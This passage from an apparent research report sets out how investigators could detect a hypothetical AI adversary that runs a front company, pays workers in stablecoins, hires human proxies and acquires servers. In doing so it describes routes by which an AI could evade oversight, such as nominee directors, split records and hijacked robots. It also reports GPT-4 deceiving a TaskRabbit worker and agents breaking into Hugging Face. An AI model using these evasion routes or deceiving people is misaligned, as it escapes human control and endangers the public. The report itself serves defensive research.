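Little of this would apply to an AI adversary, because the threshold for "significant" is so high. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives it as 12 million units of total processing performance, counted across data centres that work as one. This measure is roughly a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers,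 so it scores about 15,800, and the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Sixteen H100s would be about 2% of the threshold, and even the 72 that a larger model might need would be less than 10%.

The rule is meant to stop companies in countries of concern from training advanced models, which takes far more computing power than running one agent. Its checks also cover where a customer's parent company is based. If Ostrel is a British company with no owner in a listed country, it would pass these checks without giving false information.

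Other checks in the chip trade have the same focus. *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) describes a January 2026 policy that requires importers in China and Macau to vet their customers, including those who use the chips remotely, to keep out blacklisted organisations. These rules may still help a defender indirectly, because large data centres will need staff and records to work out who owns a customer, and a government could later ask them to apply the same methods to smaller clusters.

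### Company registries

Ostrel's entry in a company register might show who is behind it. A basic register lists directors and perhaps shareholders, but a shareholder may be a company that another company owns. Beneficial ownership rules require a company to trace the chain of owners and report the humans at the end of it. These rules usually cover anyone who holds about a quarter or more of the shares or votes, or who controls the company in some other way.

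From January 2024, the Corporate Transparency Act required most small companies in the United States, more than 30 million in all, to report their owners to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). In March 2025, after a series of court challenges, FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States. Companies formed abroad that register to do business in an American state must still report, but they can leave out owners who are US persons.

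Most states don't ask for the owners' names when somebody forms a company, so the exemption left the federal government without a central record of who owns most American businesses. Banks still check who owns their business customers, but each bank keeps that information in its own files.

In Britain, anyone can search the Companies House register for people who hold more than 25% of a company's shares or votes, or who have significant influence over it. Since November 2025, new directors have had to verify their identity. European Union countries keep ownership registers too, but in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down general public access on privacy grounds. Authorities and banks can still search them, while journalists and campaigners may have to show a legitimate interest. Volunteers like those who traced the German wiki agents could look up a British company's reported owners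 in minutes, but would find no public record for most American companies.

Even the British register could mislead somebody investigating Ostrel. Its director is a real person and would pass the identity check. An AI can't legally own shares, so a person or another company must hold Ostrel's. If the director holds them, the register would correctly list the director as the legal owner, even though the director takes instructions from an AI. British rules do cover people who control a company from behind the scenes, but Ostrel couldn't name the AI because it isn't a person.

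Company registers are more useful for comparing companies. Companies House lets anyone download much of its data in bulk, so an analyst could look for a person who directs several new and apparently unrelated businesses. A shared address is a weaker clue, because firms that set up companies for others may lawfully register thousands of them at one office.

### Payments and public ledgers

A public blockchain permanently records the sending address, receiving address, amount and time of each transfer. An address works like an account number, but anyone can create one without telling a bank. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the multi-university Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), lists this freedom from registration and identification among the features of cryptocurrency that are directly relevant to AI.

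To trace cryptocurrency, an investigator starts from an address that is already suspicious and follows the transfers until they reach a company that records its customers' identities. Many exchanges give each customer a personal deposit address and then sweep the deposits into a shared wallet. If two wallets regularly pay into the same deposit address, the same customer probably uses both, and the exchange should have that customer's name. The public trail usually stops there, because withdrawals come out of the shared wallet and only the exchange knows which customer made each one.

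US law similarly requires intermediaries to identify their customers. Allen and colleagues explain that FinCEN's 2013 guidance classifies exchangers and administrators of virtual currency as money transmitters, which must check their customers, but excludes people who simply use the currency. Since the end of 2024, EU rules have also required exchanges to pass on the names of senders and recipients when they transfer cryptocurrency to one another.

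PYMNTS's *Stablecoin KYC Debate Moves to Exchanges and Wallets* (2026) points out that a stablecoin may pass through several wallets and intermediaries between these checks, before somebody tries to change it back into dollars. In August 2026, US regulators were still deciding how customer identification rules should apply to these intermediate steps.

Stablecoin issuers can freeze their tokens, which the makers of Bitcoin cannot do. Allen and colleagues note that Circle and Tether, two of the largest issuers, do this in response to sanctions requests. If investigators had good evidence against Ostrel's wallet, the issuer could freeze the stablecoins in it before anyone knew who or what controlled it.

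The ledger could also expose connections that phone and message records miss. If an AI keeps its workers apart, link analysis will find no calls between them, but if it pays them all from one wallet, the payments connect them. If Ostrel's parcel collector became suspicious and gave the police the address that the wages came from, they could see payments from it to two other people and to an exchange, even if the collector had never heard of them. This works only if the AI pays in cryptocurrency and somebody provides the first address.

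Without that first address, the investigator has to search the ledger for wallets that behave oddly. Allen and colleagues found that AI tools for detecting fraud on blockchains work best in controlled settings with plenty of training data. Nobody has a collection of wallets known to have belonged to AI adversaries.

### Agents with wallets

Software can hold the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet and sign payments with it. Allen and colleagues consider such payments promising for AI agents because fees are low and the system is not designed around human account holders, as banking is. They describe x402, a protocol that lets a program pay for web services one request at a time, mostly in stablecoins. Earlier schemes for tiny online payments failed because people tired of deciding whether each article was worth a few cents. An agent can make such decisions quickly, within limits set by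 its user.

If a model provider accepted payment for each request without requiring an account, its records could become weaker. Its log might contain a wallet address instead of an email address and a card number, though the provider could still see the prompts.

The survey is much more cautious about what agents do with cryptocurrency now. It concludes that AI and crypto are "still in the very early stages of meaningful integration". It lists "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining them, but says researchers still have to work out which of these dangers are realistic.

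Another IC3 paper suggests that many supposedly autonomous agents may not be autonomous. It covered more than 1,900 projects and found that most AI-agent crypto platforms showed no clear evidence of agents trading on their own, according to The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence*. The platforms' tokens had a combined value of more than $3 billion.

A defender should therefore be wary of treating automatic payments as a sign of an AI adversary. Such payments show that some program has the key, but a person may have written the program and may still decide where the money goes. An intelligence specialist interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues similarly warned that analysts could overestimate how much a blockchain reveals about a particular agent.

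Agents can also publish information about themselves. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines ERC-8004, a standard with public registries for agents' identities and reputations. No authority decides who may register. Allen and colleagues point out that storing an agent's description on a blockchain preserves it but doesn't make it accurate. An investigator could check whether a suspicious wallet appears in such a registry, but most agents listed there are probably law-abiding.

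### Joining the records

Ostrel's activity is now spread across a model provider's logs, a cloud contract, a company register and a ledger. Each record shares some detail with another, so in principle an investigator could connect them all. The table assumes that Ostrel pays its bills from its bank account and that its director converts the stablecoins at an exchange.

| Records to connect | Shared detail | Who can connect them now |
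|---|---|---|
| Company filing and cloud contract | Company name and number | The cloud company |
| Bank account and suppliers | Ostrel's payments | The bank, which sees amounts but not what the computers do |
| Stablecoin wallet and director | Deposits at the exchange | The exchange |
| Wallet and workers paid in stablecoins | Transfers on the ledger | Anyone who knows the wallet's address |
| Cluster and one model account | Network address and time of requests | The cloud company and that provider, if they compare logs |
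| Prompts at both providers, the cluster and the wallet | Network address, times and payments | Nobody |

The last row would show what Ostrel is doing, where it runs and how it is funded. The cloud company can see the cluster contact both providers, but not which accounts it uses. Each provider has the prompts from its own account and a network address that belongs to the cloud company, but it doesn't know who rents the machine behind that address or what the other provider has logged. Some large technology companies sell both cloud computing and model access, so one of them might be able to connect the cluster to one account from its own records, but it would still lack the other provider's prompts.

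Bollinger and colleagues found that no single institution combines network, financial and institutional records to look for AI outside human control. Matching the records would not be difficult. If an unrelated cluster is in contact with a provider during one second in ten, the chance that it would be in contact at all of ten particular moments is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, assuming those moments are independent. Real traffic comes in busy periods, so ten requests would be weaker evidence, but an active agent makes thousands. Two companies that compared their logs could probably identify Ostrel's account with confidence.

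Even a complete match would leave some doubt about what Ostrel is. A small start-up with overseas investors might also hold stablecoins, use two model providers and have a director who does little. The prompts are the record most likely to settle the question, because they might show that no person gave the agent its current instructions.

Prompts are also the first records to disappear. Suppose the police start with the parcel collector's report and follow the trail through the exchange, Ostrel's bank and the cloud company, spending ten days on each of these four steps. They would reach the model provider on day 40. A provider that deletes prompts after 30 days would have nothing from before day 10, so if the agent had stopped work in the first week, the police could recover its bills and company filings but none of its reasoning. If the investigation began with an alert at the provider,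 investigators could save the prompts on the first day.

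## Finding people who have been recruited by an AI

If Ostrel's parcel collector went to the police, the investigation would start with a person and work back towards the AI. Counterintelligence officers, who look for people secretly working for a foreign power, often have to work back from a recruit to the handler too. Many of their methods assume that the handler is human. But a person who works for an AI still has a phone, a bank account and friends who might notice something odd.

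### How investigators find recruited people

Contact with a known handler is often the first lead to a spy. A security service works out which embassy staff are intelligence officers, follows them and investigates the people they meet. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026), an article in the CIA's journal, explains why the service needs to start with the officer. Spies sometimes hide messages in litter for someone to collect later. Scores of people in any city drop paper cups every day, and Mulligan doubts that any surveillance system could pick out the spy among them, but a service can check every cup that a suspected officer drops.

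Unexplained money can expose a recruit even if nobody has identified the handler. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, passed polygraph tests while living far beyond his government salary. *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) describes how officials missed or explained away the warning signs before a financial investigation, source reports and an interagency inquiry exposed him.

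Employers can also look for unusual access, such as an employee opening files unrelated to their job. But routine monitoring didn't catch Robert Hanssen, who worked in FBI counterintelligence while spying for Moscow, because he had legitimate access to the secrets he betrayed. The FBI identified him only after a Russian source provided physical evidence.

Once investigators have a suspect, messages and confessions can show who gave the orders. When British police broke up a Bulgarian spy ring run from a guesthouse in Great Yarmouth, they recovered tens of thousands of Telegram messages between its leader and Jan Marsalek, the fugitive who directed the ring from abroad. Two Moldovans admitted painting Stars of David around Paris for a foreign handler, according to RUSI's *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*. A friend of the recruit, or somebody who turned the job down, can tip off investigators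 much earlier.

### Russia's low-paid saboteurs

The closest human precedent for recruitment by an AI is Russia's sabotage campaign in Europe. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, European countries expelled hundreds of Russian intelligence officers working under diplomatic cover. Russia then turned to people it could hire remotely. *Quantity Has a Quality All of Its Own* (2025), from the American research organisation CNA, describes this as a move from highly trained operatives to larger numbers of recruits. A recruiter typically offers a job through a messaging app such as Telegram and pays in cryptocurrency.

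*More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, counts 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026, including 31 in Poland and 20 in France. The researchers identified 172 perpetrators, about 95% of whom had no formal connection to Russian intelligence. The largest group had roots in former Soviet states, and many were Ukrainian refugees who were short of money. Forty-four perpetrators had criminal records and 25 were aged 21 or under. Only 26 had clear pro-Kremlin views, and almost all of those still accepted payment.

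The sums were mostly small, and recruiters didn't always pay what they had promised.

| Job | Payment | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Graffiti | A few dollars | RUSI |
| Filming vandalism against a British mosque | £100 offered | ICCT |
| Installing a camera | $400 offered | RUSI |
| Reconnaissance in Poland by a Canadian teenager | About $600 in Bitcoin | RUSI |
| Sabotage by three people for Russian military intelligence | About $1,000 each in stablecoins | RUSI |
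| Burning a British police vehicle | £2,500 offered | ICCT |
| Burning an IKEA store in Vilnius | €10,000 promised, a used car delivered | RUSI |
| Murder | Up to $10,000 offered | RUSI |

Officials often call these recruits "disposable agents". In *Dismissing Russian Agents as ‘Disposable’ Misses How Espionage Works*, Riehle (2026) objects that the phrase draws attention away from recruits who are still unidentified and moving on to harder tasks. The data partly support this. In *Mapping Russia’s covert low-level agent networks in Europe*, Schuurman (2026) studied 145 agents and found that more than a third had taken part in several operations. ICCT found that about 90% of the perpetrators in its data had worked with at least one other person. Investigators therefore often have more than one operation and more than one person to investigate.

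It is harder to say what led to the arrests, because ICCT describes them case by case and gives no breakdown. Surveillance cameras recorded one man putting pro-Russian posters on the Arc de Triomphe. Other plots failed because police in several countries worked together, as when Poland and Romania stopped two incendiary parcels in October 2025. But most of the known operations went ahead. *Russia's Crime Terror Nexus* summarises an earlier version of the dataset, which had 89 successful acts and 21 foiled ones. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 and rarely identified who was behind them.

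Payment records have mostly helped after the event. In the stablecoin case, analysts traced all three payments to one broker's wallet, which could in principle have led police from one saboteur to the other two. RUSI found that authorities typically identify such wallets only after making an arrest.

One British case already looks a little like recruitment by an AI. Dylan Earl organised an arson attack on a London warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine. He had approached the Russians himself and took instructions from a Telegram account called Privet Bot. Police found the messages on his phone. Earl went ahead with the attack even though messages like these can't prove to a recruit that a person is writing them.

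### Replacing the handler with an AI

If an AI is the handler, investigators have no embassy to watch and no officer to follow. Russia's remote recruitment had already deprived them of many such targets, but some human connections remained. Some Ukrainian refugees in ICCT's data heard from someone they had known before the war who now worked for Russian military intelligence. The Moscow Times' *Russia Uses Ex-Wagner Operatives to Recruit 'Disposable' Saboteurs in Europe* (2026) reports that former recruiters for the Wagner mercenary group were looking for Europeans in financial trouble. Schuurman found that careless security sometimes exposed direct links between recruits and Russian intelligence. An AI has no old neighbours or former colleagues, so police could interview everyone a recruit knows without meeting the recruiter.

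There may be no meetings to observe either. The recruit's journeys still appear in phone and camera records, which matters because about half of the perpetrators ICCT studied travelled to the country they attacked. But the records would show only the recruit's side of the relationship.

A security service also can't persuade one of the handler's colleagues to defect, which is roughly how the FBI found Hanssen. The nearest substitute may be getting hold of the AI itself. Graves points out that people can pause, copy and interrogate an AI in ways that are impossible with a human officer. If police seized the computer where Ostrel's agent keeps its notes, they might find all three workers' names in an afternoon. But they would have to find the computer first, and they couldn't assume that the AI would answer questions honestly.

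Money is a weaker clue when the recruit is a gig worker. Ames's wealth was suspicious because he had one employer and a known salary. A gig worker may receive small payments from dozens of strangers every month, so a bank would learn almost nothing from another $25. Unusual access is as useful a clue as before, because it doesn't depend on who the handler is. If an AI recruited a technician at a data centre, the employer could still notice that the technician had entered a room or copied a file without a reason.

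In return, investigators may get better written evidence. An AI that can't meet its recruits has to send them instructions, so each recruit's phone may hold a nearly complete record of what the AI asked them to do. An inference provider may hold a second copy, unless the AI runs its own model, and even a small model might be good enough at persuading recruits. Oxford Internet Institute's *Oxford researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions* describes a 2025 study of nearly 77,000 people in which researchers trained very small models to be as persuasive as much larger ones.

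An AI that recruits many people may reuse its scripts, so two workers who have never met could show the police the same cover story with the same odd phrase in it. Each extra recruit is also another person who might report the AI.

### Evidence that AI can recruit

The best-known early case comes from safety tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in 2023. The model pretended to have a visual impairment to get a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA for it. The researchers had given the model a budget, and a human helper carried out its commands in a browser. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that early reports nonetheless presented this as a model spontaneously hiring a human. The test showed that the model could invent a lie to suit the conversation, but not that it could find and manage a worker unaided.

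Recruiting people has since become much easier for an AI. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents post jobs, choose workers and pay them. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that more than 776,000 people had signed up, by the company's own count. The company's profile at the start-up investor Y Combinator says the site is being used in live projects, including a laundromat managed by an AI. Agents can also use older sites. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal analysis, argues that an agent could commit physical crimes by hiring people through Fiverr or Upwork.

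Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined 303 listings from RentAHuman's first two weeks. The median pay was $25 per worker. Ninety-nine listings came through channels meant for software. One account posted 20 jobs under three names, including "Claude", typically 28 seconds apart. Another, called "Clawdia", advertised a job delivering an item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. A third gave "I need a body" as the reason for commissioning a robot shell design.

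None of this proves that an AI was acting alone, because a person can also post through software. Mehta and Deshkumar could not rule out a human behind any of these accounts. They also warn that some automated posts may have come through an ordinary browser, which would make their count too low.

Workers had even less information. The site's data described the poster as "human" in 300 of the 303 listings, including every one that came through a software channel. Some labels had changed by 31 May. On that date, YeckehZaare (2026) collected 779 suitable listings for *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* and found 72 with an agent or bot label. Those 72 came from only 20 displayed names, and users or the site had supplied the labels without proof. Of the listings labelled as agent or bot, 75.0% required action in the physical world, compared with 44.7% of those labelled as human.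 Even if the labels were right, a request for physical work would multiply the odds that the poster was an agent by only about 1.7.

It's also unclear how much work gets done. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes a reporter who earned nothing. Mehta and Deshkumar report that one of them completed a small task as part of an application and never heard back. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) found no general protocol that agents could use to recruit, pay and check the work of people across different institutions. An AI can use several ordinary websites instead, but each site then has a record of that use.

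Recruiting also requires persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders across 18,978 text conversations. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved it 4.6 points further. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. Giving a little money to a well-known charity is very different from setting fire to a warehouse, so a defender can't use this result to estimate how many people would commit a crime for an AI.

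*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested whether a chatbot could covertly shift people's opinions on a universal basic income. Over eight weeks, it moved them by 0.034 standard deviations, an effect small enough that it might have been zero. A single open conversation moved them about ten times as far. If recruitment works similarly, an AI would do better to make an offer than to spend months influencing somebody's politics, and the person who receives the offer can report it. But the experiment didn't test friendship or money, which recruiters have long used.

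*When AI Agents Recruit*, from RSIS at a Singapore university, found no evidence that any extremist group had used chatbots to radicalise people in an organised way, which would be a worrying precedent. In the individual cases it describes, chatbots reinforced beliefs that people already held. It recommends banning AI agents from making first contact with humans. An AI adversary would ignore the ban, but platforms could enforce it by blocking accounts. The ban would do less on job sites, where workers often make first contact by applying.

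There is strong evidence that an AI could hire people for small jobs, but much weaker evidence that one could talk ordinary people into serious crime. The Russian cases suggest that an AI might not need to be especially persuasive, because the recruiters in those cases found enough willing people by offering cash to strangers.

### Knowing proxies, deceived proxies and ordinary contractors

A knowing proxy does work that they understand is harmful or criminal. They may not know that the handler is an AI, just as many of Russia's recruits didn't know who was paying them. Traditional methods work best on knowing proxies. People who know they are committing a crime tend to hide it, and the ways they hide it, such as using a second phone or lying to their families, can give them away. Police can search a proxy's devices, and may be able to persuade the proxy to stay in contact with the handler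 while officers watch.

Some people might help an AI out of conviction. The pro-Kremlin recruits that ICCT studied had often approached the Russians themselves, and they took on more sophisticated attacks than most other recruits. Mulligan notes that many people who work on AI feel conflicted about it, and suggests that intelligence officers consider those feelings when recruiting them. An AI laboratory could reasonably watch for the same vulnerability among staff with access to its models, though doubts about AI are not evidence of disloyalty.

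A deceived proxy carries out part of a harmful plan because they believe a false story. One automated service on RentAHuman hired people to phone a public library and report what they learned. The calls may have been innocent, but Mehta and Deshkumar point out that the same arrangement could get workers to extract information from an organisation without knowing why. Surveillance is a poor way to find these people because they don't act as if they have something to hide. A public warning that describes the false story may reach them sooner. Once they know the truth, they can be excellent witnesses, unless they are too afraid of prosecution to come forward.

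An ordinary contractor does lawful work that would be the same for any customer. Ostrel's freelance technician, for example, may only keep its servers running and send an invoice. Nothing the technician does is evidence of an AI adversary, so it is more useful to investigate the customer. Investigators can usually get what they need from contracts, invoices and messages, and they have no good reason to track the technician's movements.

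People can move from one group to another. ICCT found that Russian recruiters often began with a simple, badly paid task, then offered more serious tasks for more pay. A contractor who photographed a public building in March might be a knowing proxy by June. An interviewer should therefore ask about each job separately, and ask when the worker first had doubts.

### Reporting and interviews

Recruiting many people makes an AI easier to detect only if somebody compares the reports about it. Suppose an AI hires 100 people, and each independently has a 3% chance of telling the police. The chance of at least two reports is about 80%. If the reports go at random to ten police forces that don't share information, the chance that at least one force receives two or more falls to about 31%. A single national desk that received every report would therefore be much more likely to notice that two of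 them describe the same script. It should also be able to contact model providers before they delete the relevant prompts.

People need to know that the desk exists. Grey Dynamics' *Russia's “Disposable” Agents* describes a campaign that Germany launched in September 2025 with the slogan "Don't Become a Disposable Agent". RUSI recommends aiming such warnings at the groups recruiters target, including teenagers and recent migrants, and placing them where people turn cryptocurrency into cash. It also suggests rewards for reporting recruitment attempts. A campaign about AI could also ask workers to report a suspicious job even if they don't know who is behind it.

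Job sites could report suspicious listings too. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules based on signs such as requests to create accounts or to continue the conversation on another app. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 listings, and only one of those was harmless. The researchers tested the rules on the same listings they had studied, so the rules would probably be less accurate on other listings. The rules were also designed to detect abusive jobs rather than AI employers, and would not flag an ordinary request to collect a parcel.

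When a worker does come forward, an interviewer could ask:

- How did you first hear about the job, and who contacted whom?
- Which accounts, phone numbers and websites did the employer use?
- Has anyone you know met the employer in person?
- What happened when you asked an unexpected question or refused a task?
- What proof of the work did you have to provide, and where did you send it?
- Which account, wallet or company paid you?
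- Did the employer ask for your identity documents, or ask you to open an account or sign anything?
- Did you bring anyone else into the work?

The answers about proof can be useful because some of the listings that Mehta and Deshkumar found told workers to submit results to a particular web address, which could lead investigators to the employer's server. Reply speed is less reliable. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI answered in under a second with an average of 294 words, while elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. But slow, short replies don't show that the employer is human, because the researchers also made the AI write at human speed and length, and it was still as persuasive as debaters who had practised against it.

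The interviewer should see the original messages on the phone and check payments independently. Mulligan warns that informants can use language models to invent convincing reports, and a reward would give them a reason to do so. The interview is also best held in person. Mulligan expects that in a serious loss-of-control incident, an AI could compromise phones and email, but face-to-face methods would still work. Even in a less serious case, the worker's phone may be running an app that the employer chose.

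### Protecting innocent workers

Most people who take jobs from AI agents will have done nothing wrong, so even an accurate test could cause a lot of harm. Mulligan cites a system that uses facial movements to tell liars from truthful people with 98% accuracy in a laboratory, and expects it to do worse in the field. Suppose police used it on 1,000 gig workers, ten of whom were lying, and it was right 98% of the time for both groups. It would flag about ten liars and 20 honest people, so about two-thirds of the people it flagged would be innocent.

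Nationality would also be a poor guide. Participants in RUSI's workshop thought Russia had deliberately recruited Ukrainians in Poland to turn the public against refugees. An AI might have no such preference, and RentAHuman's early listings covered 46 countries. Police who focused on migrants because of the Russian cases could miss most of an AI's recruits and discourage recruited migrants from reporting.

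Workers also face a risk from the information they hand over. YeckehZaare found that 30.9% of the listings asked for something that identified the worker. If an AI used a worker's documents to open an account, police could trace the account to that worker. A reporting desk should therefore give everyone who comes forward a dated record of what they disclosed and which documents they had sent. Workers could show this record to a bank or another police force if their name came up in a later investigation.

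## Watching the places where an AI must act in the physical world

Ostrel's agent hired a parcel collector because it could not pick up computer equipment itself. When an AI has to act in the physical world like this, cameras, couriers and banks may record what happens, just as they would for a human criminal. Some of the places where it acts also have controls that governments and companies created to stop weapons smuggling, money laundering or terrorism. These controls can work even if nobody suspects an AI, but they usually lead to whoever bought, signed for or carried something.

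### Computers, premises and electricity

To run on machines that no cloud company can switch off, an AI has to get someone to buy and install them. Governments check sales of advanced AI chips mainly when the chips cross a border. An exporter who applies for a licence names the buyer, the final user and the destination, so investigators can use the application to trace the chips to a company and a building. But a British company that buys 16 GPUs from a British reseller needs no export licence. The reseller still has an invoice, a delivery address and often the serial numbers, so police who find a server may be able to learn who first bought it.

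The buyer then needs somewhere to put the machines. A data centre that rents out space normally logs and films everyone who enters. The landlord of a small industrial unit may ask for references, and an insurer may ask what the tenant does there, but neither is likely to check what the computers are running. The records from all three identify the tenant and perhaps the technician.

Electricity use is harder to disguise in large amounts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes watching power grids and off-grid generators for secret data centres. It estimates that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each, and cites an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts. An intelligence agency could examine 500 sites one by one. But 10 megawatts would run about 7,700 H100s, and an AI adversary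 might need far fewer. One of Bollinger and colleagues' experts thought 16 GPUs might be enough for a frontier-capable system, and those would draw about 21 kilowatts.

Drawing 21 kilowatts would take up nearly the whole supply of a British house with a 100-amp main fuse, but it would be unremarkable in a workshop. Power use is also becoming a weaker signal, because chips' performance per watt has been rising about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, the same computing would need about a quarter of the power after three years.

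Police can't tell from unusual heat or power use alone what is causing it. In May 2021 West Midlands Police raided an industrial unit in Sandwell that they thought was a cannabis farm, because a police drone had detected a lot of heat and people had been visiting at odd times. Inside, officers found about 100 computers mining Bitcoin with stolen electricity. Similar signs might lead police to an AI's computers, but they would then need a specialist to work out what the machines were doing.

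### Laboratory orders, cash and signatures

Companies that make DNA to order are one of the few checks on what a customer is trying to make. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, compare each requested sequence with the sequences of dangerous organisms and toxins, and also check the customer. They agree to keep the records for at least eight years. If a suspicious order came from an AI, the records would show the delivery address and the laboratory or company whose name the AI had used.

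Under European Union law, sellers of chemicals that can be used to make explosives must also report suspicious purchases, normally within 24 hours. Workshops that make metal parts keep drawings and invoices, but they are not usually required to ask what a part is for unless it is a weapon component or needs an export licence. Both kinds of record lead to the customer, who may be a proxy unaware of the final use.

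A person turning cryptocurrency into cash usually deals with an exchange, a broker or a cash machine. An exchange's identity check or a cash machine's camera may show who collected the money. But American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 financial year, according to FinCEN, and a report that a company director had converted a few thousand dollars of stablecoins would look much like many others.

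Leases, bank mandates and company filings need a signature from somebody with legal standing. A notary checks the signatory's identity and often records the signing in a journal. An electronic signing service records the time, email address and network address, which shows only that someone or something had access to the email account. Either record leads back to the named signatory.

### Robots and drones

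An AI with a robot could act in the physical world without hiring anyone. Buying a robot leaves an invoice, and many countries require drone owners to register. In the United States, most registered drones must also broadcast an identifier and their position. Manufacturers may also have records. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) found that the Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid, collects data for its manufacturer, so the company might be able to tell investigators where a robot went and what it did.

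An AI might not need to buy a robot, however, because millions of robots, drones and self-driving cars are already in use. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (2025), by Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, warns that an adversary could be one software update away from controlling many of them. Such a takeover would involve no new purchase or delivery, and a hijacked machine's registration would identify the victim who owns it.

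*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise built around this kind of attack. Current and former officials and policy analysts played US cabinet-level advisers in four runs. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The deaths and crashes were obvious, but nobody knew who had caused them. Players wanted to confront China if it had launched the attack but cooperate with China if a rogue AI had done so, and they didn't think the United States could easily do both.

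The players also wanted to shut down only the riskiest machines, but realised they would need to know which machines were in use across the country, and that many had probably come from foreign manufacturers. The exercise suggests that it would be useful to have a register of robots and their makers before a crisis. It tested people's decisions in an invented crisis, so it isn't evidence that an AI could carry out the attack.

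### Ranking the touchpoints

A touchpoint is most useful to a defender if an AI adversary would find it hard to avoid and few ordinary businesses have a similar one. These two qualities often conflict. If 90% of AI adversaries and 90% of small companies received deliveries, a delivery would not change the odds that the recipient was an adversary. If 5% of adversaries ordered a dangerous DNA sequence, compared with one in 10,000 companies, an order would multiply those odds by 500, but a defender who relied on it would miss 95% of adversaries. If half of adversaries bought AI servers, compared with one in 200 companies, a purchase would multiply the odds by 100, and the defender would miss only half of adversaries.

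Nobody has measured these rates for real AI adversaries. The order in the table is therefore a judgement, with the most useful touchpoint first.

| Touchpoint | Existing control | Where the trail leads | Hard to do without? | Rare in ordinary commerce? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying and housing AI servers | Export licences; sellers' and landlords' checks | The buyer and the building | Yes, if the AI wants its own machines | Fairly rare outside technology companies |
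| Drawing power for them | The network operator's approval for a large supply | The building and bill payer | Yes, if the AI wants its own machines | Only in large amounts or odd places |
| Ordering from a laboratory | Screening of DNA orders and customers | The customer and delivery address | Only for a few plans | Yes, if the sequence is dangerous |
| Turning cryptocurrency into cash | Identity checks; suspicious-transaction reports | Whoever collects the money | Sometimes | No |
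| Signing documents | Identity checks by banks, notaries and registries | The signatory | Sometimes | No |
| Operating robots or drones | Registration; manufacturers' data | The owner, who may be a victim | No | Less so each year |
| Receiving deliveries | Couriers' records; customs declarations | The collector and the address | Yes, if the plan needs goods | No |

Servers rank first partly because tracing them can lead to the AI itself. The other points of physical contact mostly lead to people who work for it or property it has taken over. Deliveries rank last as a warning sign, but a delivery record can be very useful once an investigator has another reason for suspicion, because it connects a seller, a person and a place.

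### Following one parcel

Suppose Ostrel's agent has started assembling its own machines so it can stop renting its cluster. A parcel shop owner who has seen a police warning about AIs that hire people reports that the same customer collects heavy boxes of computer parts every Tuesday.

The shop's camera shows the collector's face at 2.10pm. Police find no match in their custody photographs, because the collector has never been arrested. The courier's record is more useful. It shows that a parcel from an electronics reseller to Ostrel Ltd was released at 2.10pm, and it includes a mobile number for delivery messages. Police use the number to trace the collector. They could have done this without the camera, and if the report had arrived two months later, the shop would probably have deleted the footage but the courier would still have had its record.

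The collector shows officers the job advert, which offered £20 a parcel, and many messages from an employer the collector has never met. The job site has an account in Ostrel's name. A person or an AI logged in from a cloud company's network address and paid for the advert from Ostrel's bank account. The bank has the director's passport details and photograph, but the director, like the collector, answered an advert and takes instructions from a messaging account.

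The police can trace the people involved only as far as the director, whom nobody recruited in person. They still have the network address and the wallet used to pay the collector's wages, but to use them they have to move from watching people to examining the records of cloud companies, exchanges and model providers.

Officers can also follow the parcel forwards. The collector has taken 11 boxes to a unit on an industrial estate, where the freelance technician has been assembling the parts. If the agent has already moved there, a search might recover its model, notes and logs. If it still runs on the rented cluster, a raid may recover only spare equipment. Before any raid, officers would do better to ask the cloud company to preserve its records and prepare to isolate the cluster.

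### Whether an AI has to act physically

This surveillance is useful only if the AI needs something physical that it doesn't already have. An AI adversary might do enormous damage without buying any chips. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so from OpenAI's own computers. Human attackers have also done great harm from a distance. The White House estimated that NotPetya, malicious software that Russian military intelligence released in 2017, caused more than $10 billion of damage worldwide. The attackers needed food and a place to work, but they didn't have to send their victims anything physical.

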